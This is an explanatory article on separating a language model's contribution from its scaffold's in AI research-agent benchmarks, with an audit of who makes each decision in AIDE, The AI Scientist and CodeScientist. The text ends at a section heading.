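# Fixed workflows in AI research agents: separating the model's contribution from the pipeline's

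## Models, scaffolds and fixed workflows

AI research agents are software systems that use a language model to do research, most often in machine learning. They write training code, run experiments, read the results and sometimes draft a paper. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) divides the work into six stages: literature review, idea generation, experimental preparation, experimental execution, scientific writing and paper generation. Most of the systems it surveys are strong in two or three of these stages. A few, such as The AI Scientist, run from an idea to a finished manuscript.

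The language model is one part of an AI research agent. People write a program around it, which may fix in advance which stage comes first, when each stage ends and what the next one receives. Benchmarks grade the agent's final output, so the score combines the model's contribution with the program's. Anyone who wants to know how good the model is has to separate the two.

### How a model becomes an agent

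A language model takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. Its reply may contain a request to run a command, but other software has to run the command.

That other software is the scaffold. Suppose the task is to improve a program that identifies trees from photographs of their leaves. The scaffold first builds a prompt from the task, some standing instructions and a description of the available tools, perhaps a command shell and a file editor. The model replies with text that includes a request, such as to list the files in the data folder. The scaffold extracts the request, runs it on a machine and captures the output. It then adds both to the history and sends that back as the next prompt. The model's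 next reply can use the file names to make a new request. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the run reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

A scaffold's code can be very short. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, runs the whole cycle in about 100 lines of Python, with one loop, one tool (the shell), a list of messages that only grows, and limits on cost and steps. At the other end of the sample, Claude Code gives the model 43 tools. Longer scaffolds also do more to the message history. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so on a long task someone has to write rules for what to shorten or drop as the window fills, and the model works from what remains.

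Four terms need fixed meanings.

- The **model** is the trained language model at a stated reasoning setting, without the software around it. The setting matters because many models let the user choose how much they reason before they answer, and the same model can behave differently at low and high effort.
- The **scaffold** is all the software and fixed prompts that turn a model into an agent.
- An **agent**, in the loose everyday sense, is the two together.
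- A **system** is one model running in one scaffold. It is the thing that receives a benchmark score.

Other sources use these terms inconsistently. Many engineers say "harness" for scaffold, and Barbaste and colleagues treat the two words as near-synonyms. The Hugging Face glossary uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the code that runs the loop. An evaluation harness, by contrast, runs a finished agent on test tasks and grades the results. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) proposes a stricter definition, under which an agent harness must have a loop, a tool interface, active management of the context and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. A fixed pipeline that calls the model once per stage does not meet the first condition. The wider sense of "scaffold" is better for dividing up credit,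 since a pipeline with no loop contributes to a score too.

### Integration

A small research project on the leaf photographs might have five steps: load the data, train a baseline classifier, change one thing (say, add a mirrored copy of every training image), compare the two classifiers, and write up the result. Even if a model does each step well when a person asks for them one at a time, that doesn't show it can do the research, because something still has to join the steps.

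A researcher has to decide what to do next, such as whether the baseline is good enough to compare against or needs more tuning. She also has to carry results from one step to another. Both classifiers must be tested on the same held-out images for the comparison to be meaningful, so the fourth step needs the exact data split made in the first, together with the baseline's settings and score. Sometimes she has to return to an earlier step. If the mirrored images raise accuracy by half a point, the gain may be luck, and a careful researcher trains both versions again from different random starting values. If accuracy jumps by thirty points, she goes back further to check whether test images slipped into the training data. She also has to choose which variant to write up when there are several, and decide when to stop.

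**Integration** means joining separate research steps into one piece of work by choosing the next step, passing results on, going back, selecting and stopping. Tie and colleagues count it among the field's gaps and describe many systems as strong at isolated stages but weak at connecting them. Their survey charts which stages each system covers, but the chart doesn't show whether the model or a programmer joined those stages.

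### Who picks the next step

A **fixed workflow** is a part of the scaffold that sets, before the run starts, the stages of the work, their order and the rules for moving between them. For the leaf task, a programmer could write five prompts, one for each step, and a script that sends them in order. The script saves each result to a file and pastes it into the next prompt. It trains every classifier three times, keeps the variant with the highest validation score and ends after the fifth reply. The model writes all the code and prose for the task but makes none of the decisions that join the steps.

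A **plain agent loop** is a scaffold that gives the model tools, such as a shell and files, and lets it decide the order of the work. In the leaf classifier example, the prompt asks for little more than a better classifier and a short report. The model might train a baseline first or forget to, and it might rerun a doubtful comparison or declare success after ten minutes. A run in this loop and a run in a fixed workflow could both end in the same two-page report with the same accuracy figure, so readers can't tell from the report alone whether the model or the workflow connected the steps.

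Engineers distinguished workflows from agents before anyone needed the distinction for attribution. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, defines workflows as systems that run models and tools through "predefined code paths", and agents as systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The simplest workflow it describes is a chain, in which each model call works on the output of the previous one and ordinary code may check the result in between. Schluntz and Zhang recommend workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters, and agents for open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be predicted. A fixed workflow is therefore a reasonable engineering choice, and it becomes a problem only when someone wants to infer the model's ability from the result.

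The distinction between workflows and agents is blurry in some cases. Schluntz and Zhang list as a workflow a pattern in which one central model breaks the task into parts and hands them to other models. Because the central model works out the parts from the input instead of having them defined beforehand, the pattern is at least partly an agent by the definition just quoted.

Hugging Face's *Workflow vs. Agent* offers a cleaner test based on who controls the next action while the system is running. The system follows a script if developers fixed the branches and stopping conditions at design time, and it is an agent if a learned policy (a rule, here inside the model, for choosing an action in a given situation) makes the choice during the run. By this test, a loop doesn't make a system an agent, because scripts can loop too. Even a group of models with assigned roles, retries and a final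 vote is a script if someone could have listed every branch in advance. A system that prints a flowchart of its plan can still be an agent if the model revises that plan partway through the run.

The test needs to be applied more carefully when the model writes a complete plan and a program then executes it without deviation. *Workflow vs. Agent* classifies this as a workflow that an AI writes anew for each task, and the program does control the steps at runtime. But the model chose their order, and attribution depends more on where a decision originated than on when the system carries it out. An account of the model's contribution should therefore credit it with choosing the order, but not with backtracking, which this setup doesn't allow.

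### Most systems mix the two

In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) found several pure cases by reading the source code of 13 open-source coding agents to see what determines each agent's next step. Agentless, a system for repairing software bugs, is at the scripted end. It consists of ten scripts that pass files between them, and later stages cannot return to earlier ones. The model generates a batch of candidate repairs independently of one another, and a majority vote selects one. In nine of the 13 agents, the model alone chooses which tools to use.

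The other systems are harder to classify. AutoCodeRover always searches first and writes the repair afterwards, but within the search phase the model calls tools over many turns and chooses what to look at. Prometheus lets the model act freely inside each stage, while the program controls the movement between stages, for instance by checking a variable that records whether the system has reproduced the bug. In Aider a human user picks the files, so the answer to Rombaut's question is neither the model nor the scaffold. Rombaut also found that 11 of the 13 systems combine more than one basic type of loop, such as retrying after a failed test. This doesn't mean that 11 systems split control between code and model, but it does mean that a label like "agentic" leaves out most of what one would need to know about a system.

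Microsoft describes the same mixture in its Agent Framework documentation, which presents a spectrum from "model decides everything" to "code decides everything". Microsoft writes that most production systems combine the two, but gives no count. In the pattern it has in mind, a workflow sets the overall process and agents handle the stages that require reasoning. The reverse is also possible, when a model in a free loop calls a scripted routine as one of its tools. Even the simplest loop is partly scripted, because someone wrote its step limit.

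The terms "workflow" and "agent" are too coarse to describe a mixed system, in which the model may choose the next step while the scaffold selects the final result.

### MLE-bench

Much of the evidence on this question comes from *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), in which a team at OpenAI turned 75 past Kaggle competitions into a test for AI systems. Kaggle hosts machine learning competitions in which entrants receive a dataset, build a predictive model and are ranked by how well it predicts data whose answers they have not seen. The 75 competitions cover subjects including text, images and signal processing. The team rated 22 of them low in complexity, meaning that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding the time spent training models. They rated 38 medium and 15 high, with high meaning that a solution would take more than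 ten hours.

A system receives the competition's description and data and must submit a file of predictions. In the standard set-up, it has 24 hours on a machine with a single Nvidia A10 graphics processor. A tool checks whether the file's format is valid but gives no score. The predictions must come from a model that the system has trained or run for the task, not from the system's own memory, and the system may not look up other people's solutions online. Chan and colleagues disqualify code that is more than 60% similar to any of 50 leading public notebooks for the competition.

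Grading requires a hidden test set, and Kaggle often keeps the original one private even after a competition closes. In those cases Chan and colleagues cut a new test set out of the public training data, usually a tenth of it. Their code scores the predictions on the competition's own metric and works out where that score would have stood on the human leaderboard. The line for a bronze medal depends on the size of the field:

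| Teams in the competition | Place needed for bronze |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 250 | Top 40% |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% |

The **medal rate** is the share of competitions in which a submission would have earned a medal of any colour, averaged over repeated runs. All medals count equally, and a near miss counts the same as a run that produced no file. The recommended minimum of three runs per competition gives 225 attempts, so each medal moves the rate by about 0.44 percentage points. The rate is an **end-to-end score**, which measures the final result of a whole run rather than any single step.

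The comparison with people is approximate, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, because human entrants faced the original test data, often with older tools. The project's code repository, OpenAI's *MLE-bench*, lists four competitions in which the supplied files leak information about the hidden test answers. In one, on predicting which requests for a free pizza succeed, a single data field reveals the outcome. OpenAI postponed the repairs to a second version of the benchmark to avoid invalidating existing entries. In the meantime, it marks entries whose developers report that their agent uses such leaks.

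### A system's score, quoted as a model's

Chan and colleagues designed MLE-bench to grade results regardless of method. The grading code reads only a file of predictions, so any system can enter, and the same predictions earn the same medals whether a person or a model decided how to spend the 24 hours. The official leaderboard lists the agent and the model in separate columns. One entry, Disarray, lists four models from three companies, and another doesn't disclose its model, so readers can't attribute results like these to a single named model.

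Writers tend to leave out the scaffold when they discuss results. The abstract of the MLE-bench paper attributes its best result, medals in 16.9% of competitions, to OpenAI's model o1-preview "with AIDE scaffolding". AIDE is a scaffold made for Kaggle competitions. Later, the paper credits "o1-preview" alone with winning seven gold medals on average, and compares this with the five that a human needs to become a Kaggle Grandmaster. The Decoder went a little further by naming only the model in its headline, *OpenAI's own AI engineering benchmark gives o1-preview top marks*. Its article reports that "the medal rate of o1-preview doubled to 34.1%" when the benchmark allowed eight attempts at each competition.

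Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. Yet the same article later credits the models with a year's progress on a software repair benchmark, saying that "LLMs have progressed from 40% to >80%". Some of that progress presumably came from better scaffolds, but the quoted figures don't show how much.

This shorthand is acceptable in a table where every row uses the same scaffold. It causes problems when someone compares the number with a figure from another scaffold, or takes it as a forecast of what the model would do without a workflow. Rombaut declined to compare the performance of his 13 agents because their published scores came from different models as well as different code. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, two Google engineers, Mullen and Gunderman (2026), describe a related problem for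 scaffold developers, who run a standard end-to-end benchmark, see the score move by a few points and "have no idea why it changed".

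## Listing who makes each decision in an automated-research system

Anyone who can read a scaffold's code and prompts can identify the decisions people made before the model ran. This audit needs no model calls, and it is worth doing before comparing scores because two systems with similar descriptions can leave very different decisions to the model.

Researchers have inspected or graded agents in related ways for other purposes. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scores the code that coordinates an agent on its impact and on human oversight, without running the agent. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts chemistry agents into four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, a person or a fixed workflow controls every consequential transition. One level per system is enough for a survey but too coarse for dividing credit between the model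 and the scaffold, since a scaffold can leave experimental design to the model and still pick the winning experiment with a line of code.

### How to carry out the audit

The audit covers seven decisions:

- which step comes next
- when a stage ends
- what the next step receives
- which candidate survives
- when to go back to earlier work
- how to spend the budget of time, money or attempts
- when to stop

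For each decision, the auditor records where it came from. There are six possible labels, illustrated here with the leaf-photograph project.

- **Code**: the program fixes the decision, whatever the model writes. For example, a script trains every classifier three times.
- **Prompt**: a written instruction demands it. A model that reads "train a baseline first" will usually comply, but it can fail to.
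- **Template**: the decision is already in the code template. A **code template** is a working program written by people that the system receives as the starting point of its experiments. If the supplied program splits the images into training and test sets, the model has no split to choose.
- **Menu**: the model picks from options that people listed, such as "tune" or "write up".
- **Model**: the scaffold leaves the decision open.
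- **Person**: someone decides during the run, for instance by picking one idea out of ten.

The work itself goes in this order.

1. Get the exact version of the code, the settings file and the prompts behind the score in question. One scaffold name often covers several configurations.
2. Start where the program starts and follow its calls. Mark every place where it can branch, repeat or end, and note what the condition depends on. A counter, a clock or an error code means Code. If the condition depends on the model's text, check whether the model could answer freely or had to pick from a list.
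3. Read the prompts for instructions about order, number of attempts and what to report. Read the template, if there is one, for datasets, baselines and measures that the model never has to choose.
4. Read a few run records. A **run record** is the stored sequence of a system's messages, actions and results during a run. It shows which instructions the model ignored, and sometimes where a person stepped in.

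When it is unclear who made a decision, it helps to ask what would have to change for the decision to be different. If only an edit to the program would change it, the label is Code. If a different model in the same program might have decided differently, the model made at least part of the decision. Many decisions have two parts, most often because code determines when a choice is made and the model then makes it, and the table should show both parts.

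### AIDE's loop, step by step

AIDE, the Kaggle scaffold behind the best result in the MLE-bench paper, is a good first case because its loop is short. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, treat machine learning engineering as a search through possible programs. Each candidate *s* is a complete Python script, and a function *h*(*s*) gives its score, such as accuracy on validation data. The goal is the script with the highest *h*(*s*). AIDE keeps every script it has tried in a tree *T*, in which each script hangs from the one it grew out of. It repeats four operations for *N* steps:

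1. Call the model with a parent script *s* and a summary Σ(*T*) of earlier attempts. The model returns a new script, *s*ₙ = *f*(*s*, Σ(*T*)).
2. Run the new script and record its score, *v*ₙ = *h*(*s*ₙ).
3. Add the script and its score to the tree, under its parent.
4. Apply a search policy, *s* = π(*T*), to choose the parent for the next step.

After *N* steps AIDE returns the script with the highest score in the tree.

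Jiang and colleagues wrote the search policy π into the program as a rule. Until the tree holds a set number of first drafts, the model must draft a new solution from scratch. After that, the policy selects a broken script that has repair attempts left, and the model must debug it. If there is none, the policy selects the best working script, and the model must improve it. Each operation has its own prompt. The improvement prompt requires exactly one change, such as a different optimizer, so that the next score measures the effect of that change alone. AIDE's released code also makes a random draw, which is not part of this rule, to determine whether a step considers debugging at all. The default settings are five drafts and 20 steps.

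Suppose someone runs AIDE on the leaf photographs with three drafts. The model writes a small network that reaches 71% validation accuracy, then a script that crashes, then a script built on a pre-trained network that reaches 84%. The draft quota is full, so the policy sends the crashed script back to the model, and the repaired version reaches 66%. Next the policy selects the 84% script for improvement. The model adds mirrored copies of the images, and accuracy rises to 86%. In the next step it changes the optimizer, and accuracy falls to 83%. In a plain agent loop, the model would have to detect the drop and undo the change. In AIDE, the policy returns to the 86% script because it is still the best one in the tree.

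So all seven decisions in the audit get the label Code. The model does everything else. It chooses the kind of classifier, the features and the training procedure, and it writes the whole script, including the code that produces the validation score. *MLE-WORLD* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that each script computes its score on a held-out part of the training data, and that a language model then reads the output and extracts both the score and a verdict on whether the script failed. The designers set the rule "keep the highest score", but the scores come from the model. If the model writes a careless split that lets copies of test images into the training set, the rule will select that script because its score is too high.

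AIDE's loop has no operation for repeating a promising experiment from new random starting values, as a careful researcher would, so a script that scores 86% by luck beats one that reliably scores 85.5%. The model can write a script that repeats its own training, but it can't make AIDE rerun an existing script before one is chosen.

Given this audit, the medals that Chan and colleagues credited to o1-preview should be read as a joint result of the model and AIDE, because the model wrote programs inside a search that people had designed. The same caution applies to many other agents, since Ko and colleagues describe AIDE as the base of most later machine learning engineering agents.

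### The AI Scientist with a code template

The AI Scientist covers the research process from idea to finished manuscript, which is more than AIDE covers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions, one that starts from a code template and one that does not.

In the template-based version, a person first supplies a program that trains a simple model on a standard problem. Yamada and colleagues tested three templates. One trains small diffusion models, which generate data by learning to remove noise. Another trains a small language model on text such as Shakespeare. The third is for studying "grokking", a sudden late jump in a network's validation accuracy. The diffusion template already contains four toy datasets of points in the plane, the network, the training loop, the quality measure and the code that saves the results. The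 model also receives the baseline's results and an instruction not to rerun the baseline.

The run then goes through three phases in a fixed order. In the first, the model proposes variations on the template, rates them, and searches the literature for up to ten rounds to decide whether each idea is novel. In the second, it plans up to five experiments, and Aider, a coding assistant, edits the template for each one. The program runs the experiments in sequence, allowing up to four repair attempts after an error and two hours per experiment. In the third, the model fills in a blank conference paper section by section from its notes and plots.

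Planning the experiments is the most important task left to the model here. The prompt sets a maximum number of runs and lets the model use fewer. The results of each experiment go into a journal that informs the next, so the model can adapt the work as it proceeds. But it can't return to the first phase if the experiments show that the idea was bad.

One generated paper shows how the audit separates the template's faults from the model's. The model proposed a diffusion network with two branches, one for overall shape and one for fine detail, and added a learned weight to balance them. An automated review objected that the experiments used only simple two-dimensional data. That weakness came from the template, because the system could not download other data. The paper also reported an increase in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement". Nobody had specified in advance how to interpret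 results, so the model was responsible for that mistake.

### What remained after the template went

Yamada and colleagues built the template-free version to remove the limits of a fixed starting program. The model now writes the first script, can choose datasets from Hugging Face's public collection (the prompt lists ten examples), and defines the measures of success once it has an idea. People used to make these choices about the content of the experiments, but none of the seven decisions in the audit moves from Template to Model.

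The order of the work did not become the model's decision. An earlier report on this version, by Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), sets out four experiment stages:

1. **Preliminary investigation** produces a minimal working prototype.
2. **Hyperparameter tuning** adjusts settings such as the learning rate to make a solid baseline.
3. **Research agenda execution** carries out the main experiments.
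4. **Ablation studies** test parts of the method to see which ones matter.

Each stage runs its own tree search, modelled on AIDE's. At every step the program chooses, with a preset probability, whether to repair a broken script or develop a working one. When it develops a working script, a language model picks which one. At the end of the stage, a language model compares the results and selects the best script, which becomes the root of the next stage. A single driver process moves the run from stage to stage by written criteria. The first stage ends when a prototype runs without errors, and the last two end when their budgets run out.

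The newer version, which uses no template, gives the model less choice in one respect. The model must tune settings before it pursues its main question and test components afterwards, whereas the template version let it plan five experiments of any kind. The program also repeats the selected experiments with different random seeds. The prompt for criticising an experiment includes the instruction "Never criticize the lack of statistical rigor because we'll take care of that later". Error bars in this system's figures are therefore weak evidence that the model knew to ask for them.

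Yamada and colleagues call their design "looser" than agents that rigidly follow fine-grained workflow graphs. That is fair within a stage, where the model may write almost any experiment, but it doesn't apply to the sequence of stages. The blogger codepointer, in *[AI-Scientist-v2] Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*, traced the main program and found about a dozen function calls in a row, with no central agent that decides among them. codepointer still calls the system autonomous, reasoning that a merely automated one would run a prewritten experiment. Both observations are correct, because the model writes the experiments but doesn't choose the order of the stages.

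An auditor also needs the code, because the documents can be inconsistent. Yamada and colleagues give two different rules for ending the tuning stage. Their methods section requires that the training curves settle and that the script run on at least two datasets, while their supplement requires that the new code beat the baseline. The difference matters for attribution because a program can compare two numbers by itself, but a person or a model must judge whether a curve has settled. Prompts can also misdescribe the system. The idea-generation prompt in the template-free version still asks for proposals that can start "from the provided codebase", though the system provides none.

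This version uses several models, which raises the question of which one the audit is about. The 2026 paper lists o3 for ideas and for criticism of code, Claude Sonnet 4 for writing code, GPT-4o for looking at figures and o4-mini for reviewing. The default settings that codepointer found differ, dividing the jobs among Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini, o1-preview and GPT-4o. Yamada and colleagues assigned the roles after small pilot runs, so people also decided which model did each job.

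### CodeScientist

In *CODESCIENTIST*, Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) call their system semi-automated and specify where people are involved. A researcher supplies a list of papers and a library of code blocks, which are short, checked examples of common tasks such as calling a language model or drawing a plot. Like a template, the blocks determine in advance how to carry out those tasks, though they don't make up a complete experiment. For their main test, on software agents and simulated environments, Jansen and colleagues used 57 papers and ten blocks.

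The program draws two papers at random and prompts the model to combine or extend them into new ideas that the code blocks can support. This produced about 2,000 ideas. A domain expert went through a sample until they had 50 that looked feasible and different from one another, and added two or three sentences of advice to each. The model then turned each idea into a plan.

After that, the model writes the experiment, sees the output, and judges whether the experiment ran successfully and did what the plan required. If not, it revises the code and tries again. It begins with a cheap pilot and moves on to the full experiment when it considers the pilot complete. The program intervenes only when an experiment reaches a hard limit of 25 debugging rounds, six hours or $10. Of 250 runs, five for each idea, 41% finished successfully, 32% used up their debugging rounds and 18% ran out of time.

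The system flagged 19 results as interesting. Three outside reviewers read the generated papers, and a majority found 13 both minimally sound and at least slightly novel. One of the researchers then examined the code and tried to replicate the results, which eliminated seven more and left six. In one case, the paper credited an agent's success to a graph that the agent built but never used.

Jansen and colleagues also ran the system with less human help. When they removed the expert's comments but kept the 50 selected ideas, the system found four of the same six results. In a pilot without any human input, two of 100 ideas led to a result that passed internal review, compared with six of 50 in the main test. The pilot's lower success rate is what one would expect if selecting ideas were a large part of the work. However, they warn that results vary a great deal between identical runs and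 that tests large enough to settle the matter would cost too much.

### The completed audit

The table below compares the four systems. It is based on their published descriptions, so anyone auditing a particular score should check each entry against the code that produced that score.

| Decision | The AI Scientist, with template | The AI Scientist, template-free | AIDE | CodeScientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
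| Next step | Code: order of phases. Model: plan of experiments | Code: four stages, and repair or refine within each | Code: draft, debug or improve | Code: order of phases. Model: next revision of an experiment |
| End of a stage | Model, up to a cap in code | Code: written exit rules (two accounts of the tuning stage) | Code: number of drafts, depth of repairs | Model judges an experiment complete, up to a cap in code |
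| What passes on | Template: baseline results. Prompt: notes for the write-up | Code: best script and a condensed journal | Code: parent script and summary | Code: plan, program, results and logs |
| Surviving candidate | Menu: each idea novel or not | Menu: a model picks the best script. Person: choices for the workshop | Code: highest validation score | Person: 50 ideas. Model: flags interesting results |
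| Going back | Code: retries after errors | Code: repairs by set probability, within a stage | Code: any earlier script the rule selects | Model: revises after reading the output |
| Budget | Code: five experiments, two hours each. Model: how many to use | Code: number of scripts per stage, one hour each | Code: number of steps | Code: limits on money, time and debugging |
| Stopping | Code: after the paper | Code: after the paper | Code: after the last step | Code: after five attempts per idea and a joint analysis |

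In all four columns, a program ends the project. None of these systems lets the model decide partway through that the question is poor and switch to another, so a success by any of them gives no direct evidence that its model could make that judgement.

The table doesn't show that the models lack these abilities. A model that never had to choose the next stage might have chosen well. The labels also don't measure how much each decision contributed to a score, so the number of cells marked Code can't be converted into a percentage of credit. Always returning to the best script might affect the score far more than fixing the number of steps at 20. Measuring a decision's effect requires an experiment that changes the decision.

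### Better models in the same pipeline

Yamada and colleagues draw two main conclusions from The AI Scientist's results, and the audit is relevant to both. The first is that the papers improve as the underlying models improve. They ran the system with 11 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Sonnet 4, and scored the papers with an automated reviewer. Papers from models released later scored higher, and the correlation was statistically significant (p < 0.00001). Each point in the comparison represents only a few papers, six in the template-free version and three in the version with templates.

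The automated reviewer uses o4-mini to write five independent reviews of a manuscript, then calls the same model once more to combine them. Yamada and colleagues tested it on papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and compared its verdicts with the real decisions. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Guessing gives about 50%.

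| | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |
| Human committee judged against another, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% |

The 2025 papers are the cleaner test because they appeared after o4-mini's training data ended. Overall, the reviewer agrees with human decisions about as well as one committee agreed with another, although the human figure comes from a different conference and set of papers. Unlike the committees, however, the reviewer errs toward acceptance, accepting about half of the papers that people rejected. This is a drawback for judging machine-written papers, since most of them are weak. The test also used papers written by people, so it doesn't establish that the reviewer ranks generated papers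 correctly. A reviewer that rewards fluent prose would favour papers from newer models even if their experiments were no better.

If the scores are roughly right, newer models seem to do better at the jobs the pipeline gives them, which include proposing ideas, writing and repairing code, and drafting text. The workflow alone can't explain the rise in scores, because it stayed nearly the same while the models changed. It was not exactly constant, since the published settings allow either 16 or 20 scripts in each of the first two stages.

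The result can't show that newer models got better at running a research project, because every model worked through stages that people had put in order. A newer model may have raised the average by crashing less often, which leaves more of a fixed budget for useful experiments. Some of the gain may also come from handling the scaffold's formats better. With the diffusion template, Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned 37 of 51 ideas into finished papers and GPT-4o turned 16, largely because GPT-4o struggled with LaTeX, the typesetting language the system requires. Their finished papers received similar average scores, 2.97 and 2.81. DeepSeek Coder often failed to produce edits that Aider could read. A scaffold with plainer formats might have narrowed these gaps.

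The same paper has evidence that quality also depends on decisions outside the model. Yamada and colleagues kept Claude Sonnet 4 as the model and varied the total number of scripts that the last two experiment stages could try from four to 32. Papers scored higher with larger budgets. Each average is based on 30 reviews of only six papers, five per paper, so the error bars probably understate the uncertainty. Still, someone who saw only the two end-to-end scores could easily attribute the difference to the models.

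### One paper above the workshop's threshold

The other conclusion concerns peer review. Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers from the template-free version to an ICLR 2025 workshop that invites negative results in deep learning. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, and its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The other two did not meet the threshold. The researchers withdrew the highest-scoring paper, as planned from the start, but the organisers said that they would very probably have accepted it otherwise. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference.

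People did not edit the papers, but they chose which work went forward at every stage. The published counts are as follows.

| Submitted paper | Ideas to choose from | Experiment attempts | Complete write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization (scored above the threshold) | 25, shared | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise | 25, shared | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

Researchers filtered for substance as well as form, checking whether an idea fitted the workshop and seemed feasible for current models, whether the code ran and tested the stated hypothesis, and whether the finished paper had broken citations or missing figures. For the paper on pest detection, they also chose real-world datasets and changed the prompt to steer the system towards applied topics.

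Yamada and colleagues argue that the filtering only saved money, because without it the system would have produced the same three papers along with many worse ones. This is a good reply to the suspicion that people secretly wrote the work. Within this pipeline, the models produced the ideas, code and text of a paper that three reviewers considered good enough for a workshop.

But even on that reply, humans decided which candidate survived. A system that writes 24 versions of a paper and can't tell which one to submit has left part of the research undone, and human selection can raise the reported result. The automated reviewer might not have been able to replace that human choice. With its standard conference prompt, it rated all three submissions below the bar, and it rated the successful paper above the bar only after the researchers had adjusted the prompt to a workshop's standards. Measuring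 how good the system is without human selection would require reviews of write-ups drawn at random from the whole pool, or of papers the system had picked itself.

The reviewers' score also does not establish that the experiments were sound. The paper tested whether a certain penalty during training helps a network handle new combinations of familiar parts, using arithmetic expressions that the system generated. Yamada and colleagues inspected the code and found that about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set, because the program had drawn both sets at random without checking for duplicates. Catching such a leak requires going back from a finished result to the first step, and the four stages include no explicit check for it. The model could have added one to its own script, but in this run it did not.

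## Deciding what the model's share of a score means

An audit identifies who made each decision. Measuring the model's contribution also requires replacing the model or the scaffold and seeing how the score changes, and the result depends on the replacement. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) makes this point about parts of a scaffold. Crediting a part requires a specific comparison that defines what the part changes, which outcome it affects and what resources it uses. "How much of this score is the model?" has several correct answers because it doesn't specify a comparison.

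### Five questions behind one

Suppose we run a weak model and a strong model on the same benchmark, each once in a plain agent loop and once in a pipeline (here, a scaffold with a fixed workflow). These scores and all figures calculated from them below are fictional.

| Invented scores | Plain agent loop | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10 | 30 |
| Strong model | 50 | 55 |

The developers publish the 55. A reader who asks how much of it is the model could mean any of the following.

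| Question | Answer here | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| What does the better model add in this pipeline? | 25 (from 30 to 55) | Whether to pay for a better model in a pipeline that already exists |
| What does this pipeline add for this model? | 5 (from 50 to 55) | Whether to build, buy or keep the pipeline |
| How well does the model do on average over many scaffolds? | 52.5, over these two | Which model to choose before anyone has settled on a scaffold |
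| How well does the model do in a plain agent loop? | 50 | Whether to trust the model to join the steps of a project itself |
| What is the model's best score in any scaffold? | At least 55 | How much to prepare for what other people could do with the model |

Yamada and colleagues' comparison of 11 models in The AI Scientist answers only the first question.

The average needs a stated list of scaffolds, because adding bad ones would lower it without any change in the model. The plain-loop score comes closest to measuring integration, but a plain loop is still a scaffold, and a model can fail in it because of the loop's tools or limits. The best score matters most to someone deciding whether a model is safe to release, since users may build better scaffolds than the evaluators did. Experiments can only establish a minimum for the best score, which testing more scaffolds may raise.

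Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, describe a similar confusion on public leaderboards. People read the same score as a property of the model when they compare models, as a sign of the field's progress when they track a benchmark, and as a property of the whole agent when they decide what to deploy. Zhang and colleagues consider only the last reading well defined.

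In published figures for software-engineering agents, the effect of the model and the effect of the scaffold can be hard to separate. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that the SWE-agent scaffold, with added tools, solved 49.0% of its problems with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. This gain comes from using a better model in the same scaffold. The survey also lists GPT-4o at 23.2% in SWE-agent and 38.8% in Agentless, a gain from changing the scaffold. A third set of figures ranges from 73.2% to 77.6% for "Claude Opus 4/4.5" in three scaffolds. At least two of these entries use different versions of the model, so some of the spread may come from the newer version rather than the scaffold.

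### When one effect depends on the other

In the invented example, the pipeline adds 20 points for the weak model and 5 for the strong one. The **interaction** is how much a scaffold's effect differs between models, here 5 − 20 = −15. Comparing the models first gives the same result, since the strong model beats the weak one by 40 points in the plain loop and 25 in the pipeline, and 25 − 40 = −15.

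The interaction would be negative if the pipeline supplied something the strong model already does unaided, such as returning to the best script after a failed change. It would be positive if only a strong model could use what the scaffold offers. As an example of an interaction, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a scaffold emphasising self-checking should help an overconfident model more than a cautious one.

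*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) has a table with the same layout and real results. Liu tested models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct one. The model had only search tools in one scaffold, and in the other it also had four blocks of instructions, on planning, memory, reasoning and reflection.

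| | Tools only | Tools and four other parts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.284 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.369 | 0.372 |

The extra parts lowered the small model's score by 0.074 and raised the large model's by 0.003, so the interaction is +0.077. The exact values are uncertain because each score comes from one run over 100 questions and Liu compressed the large model to fit the hardware. But someone who tested only the small model would have removed the extra parts, while someone who tested only the large one would have found them harmless.

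### Splitting the gain

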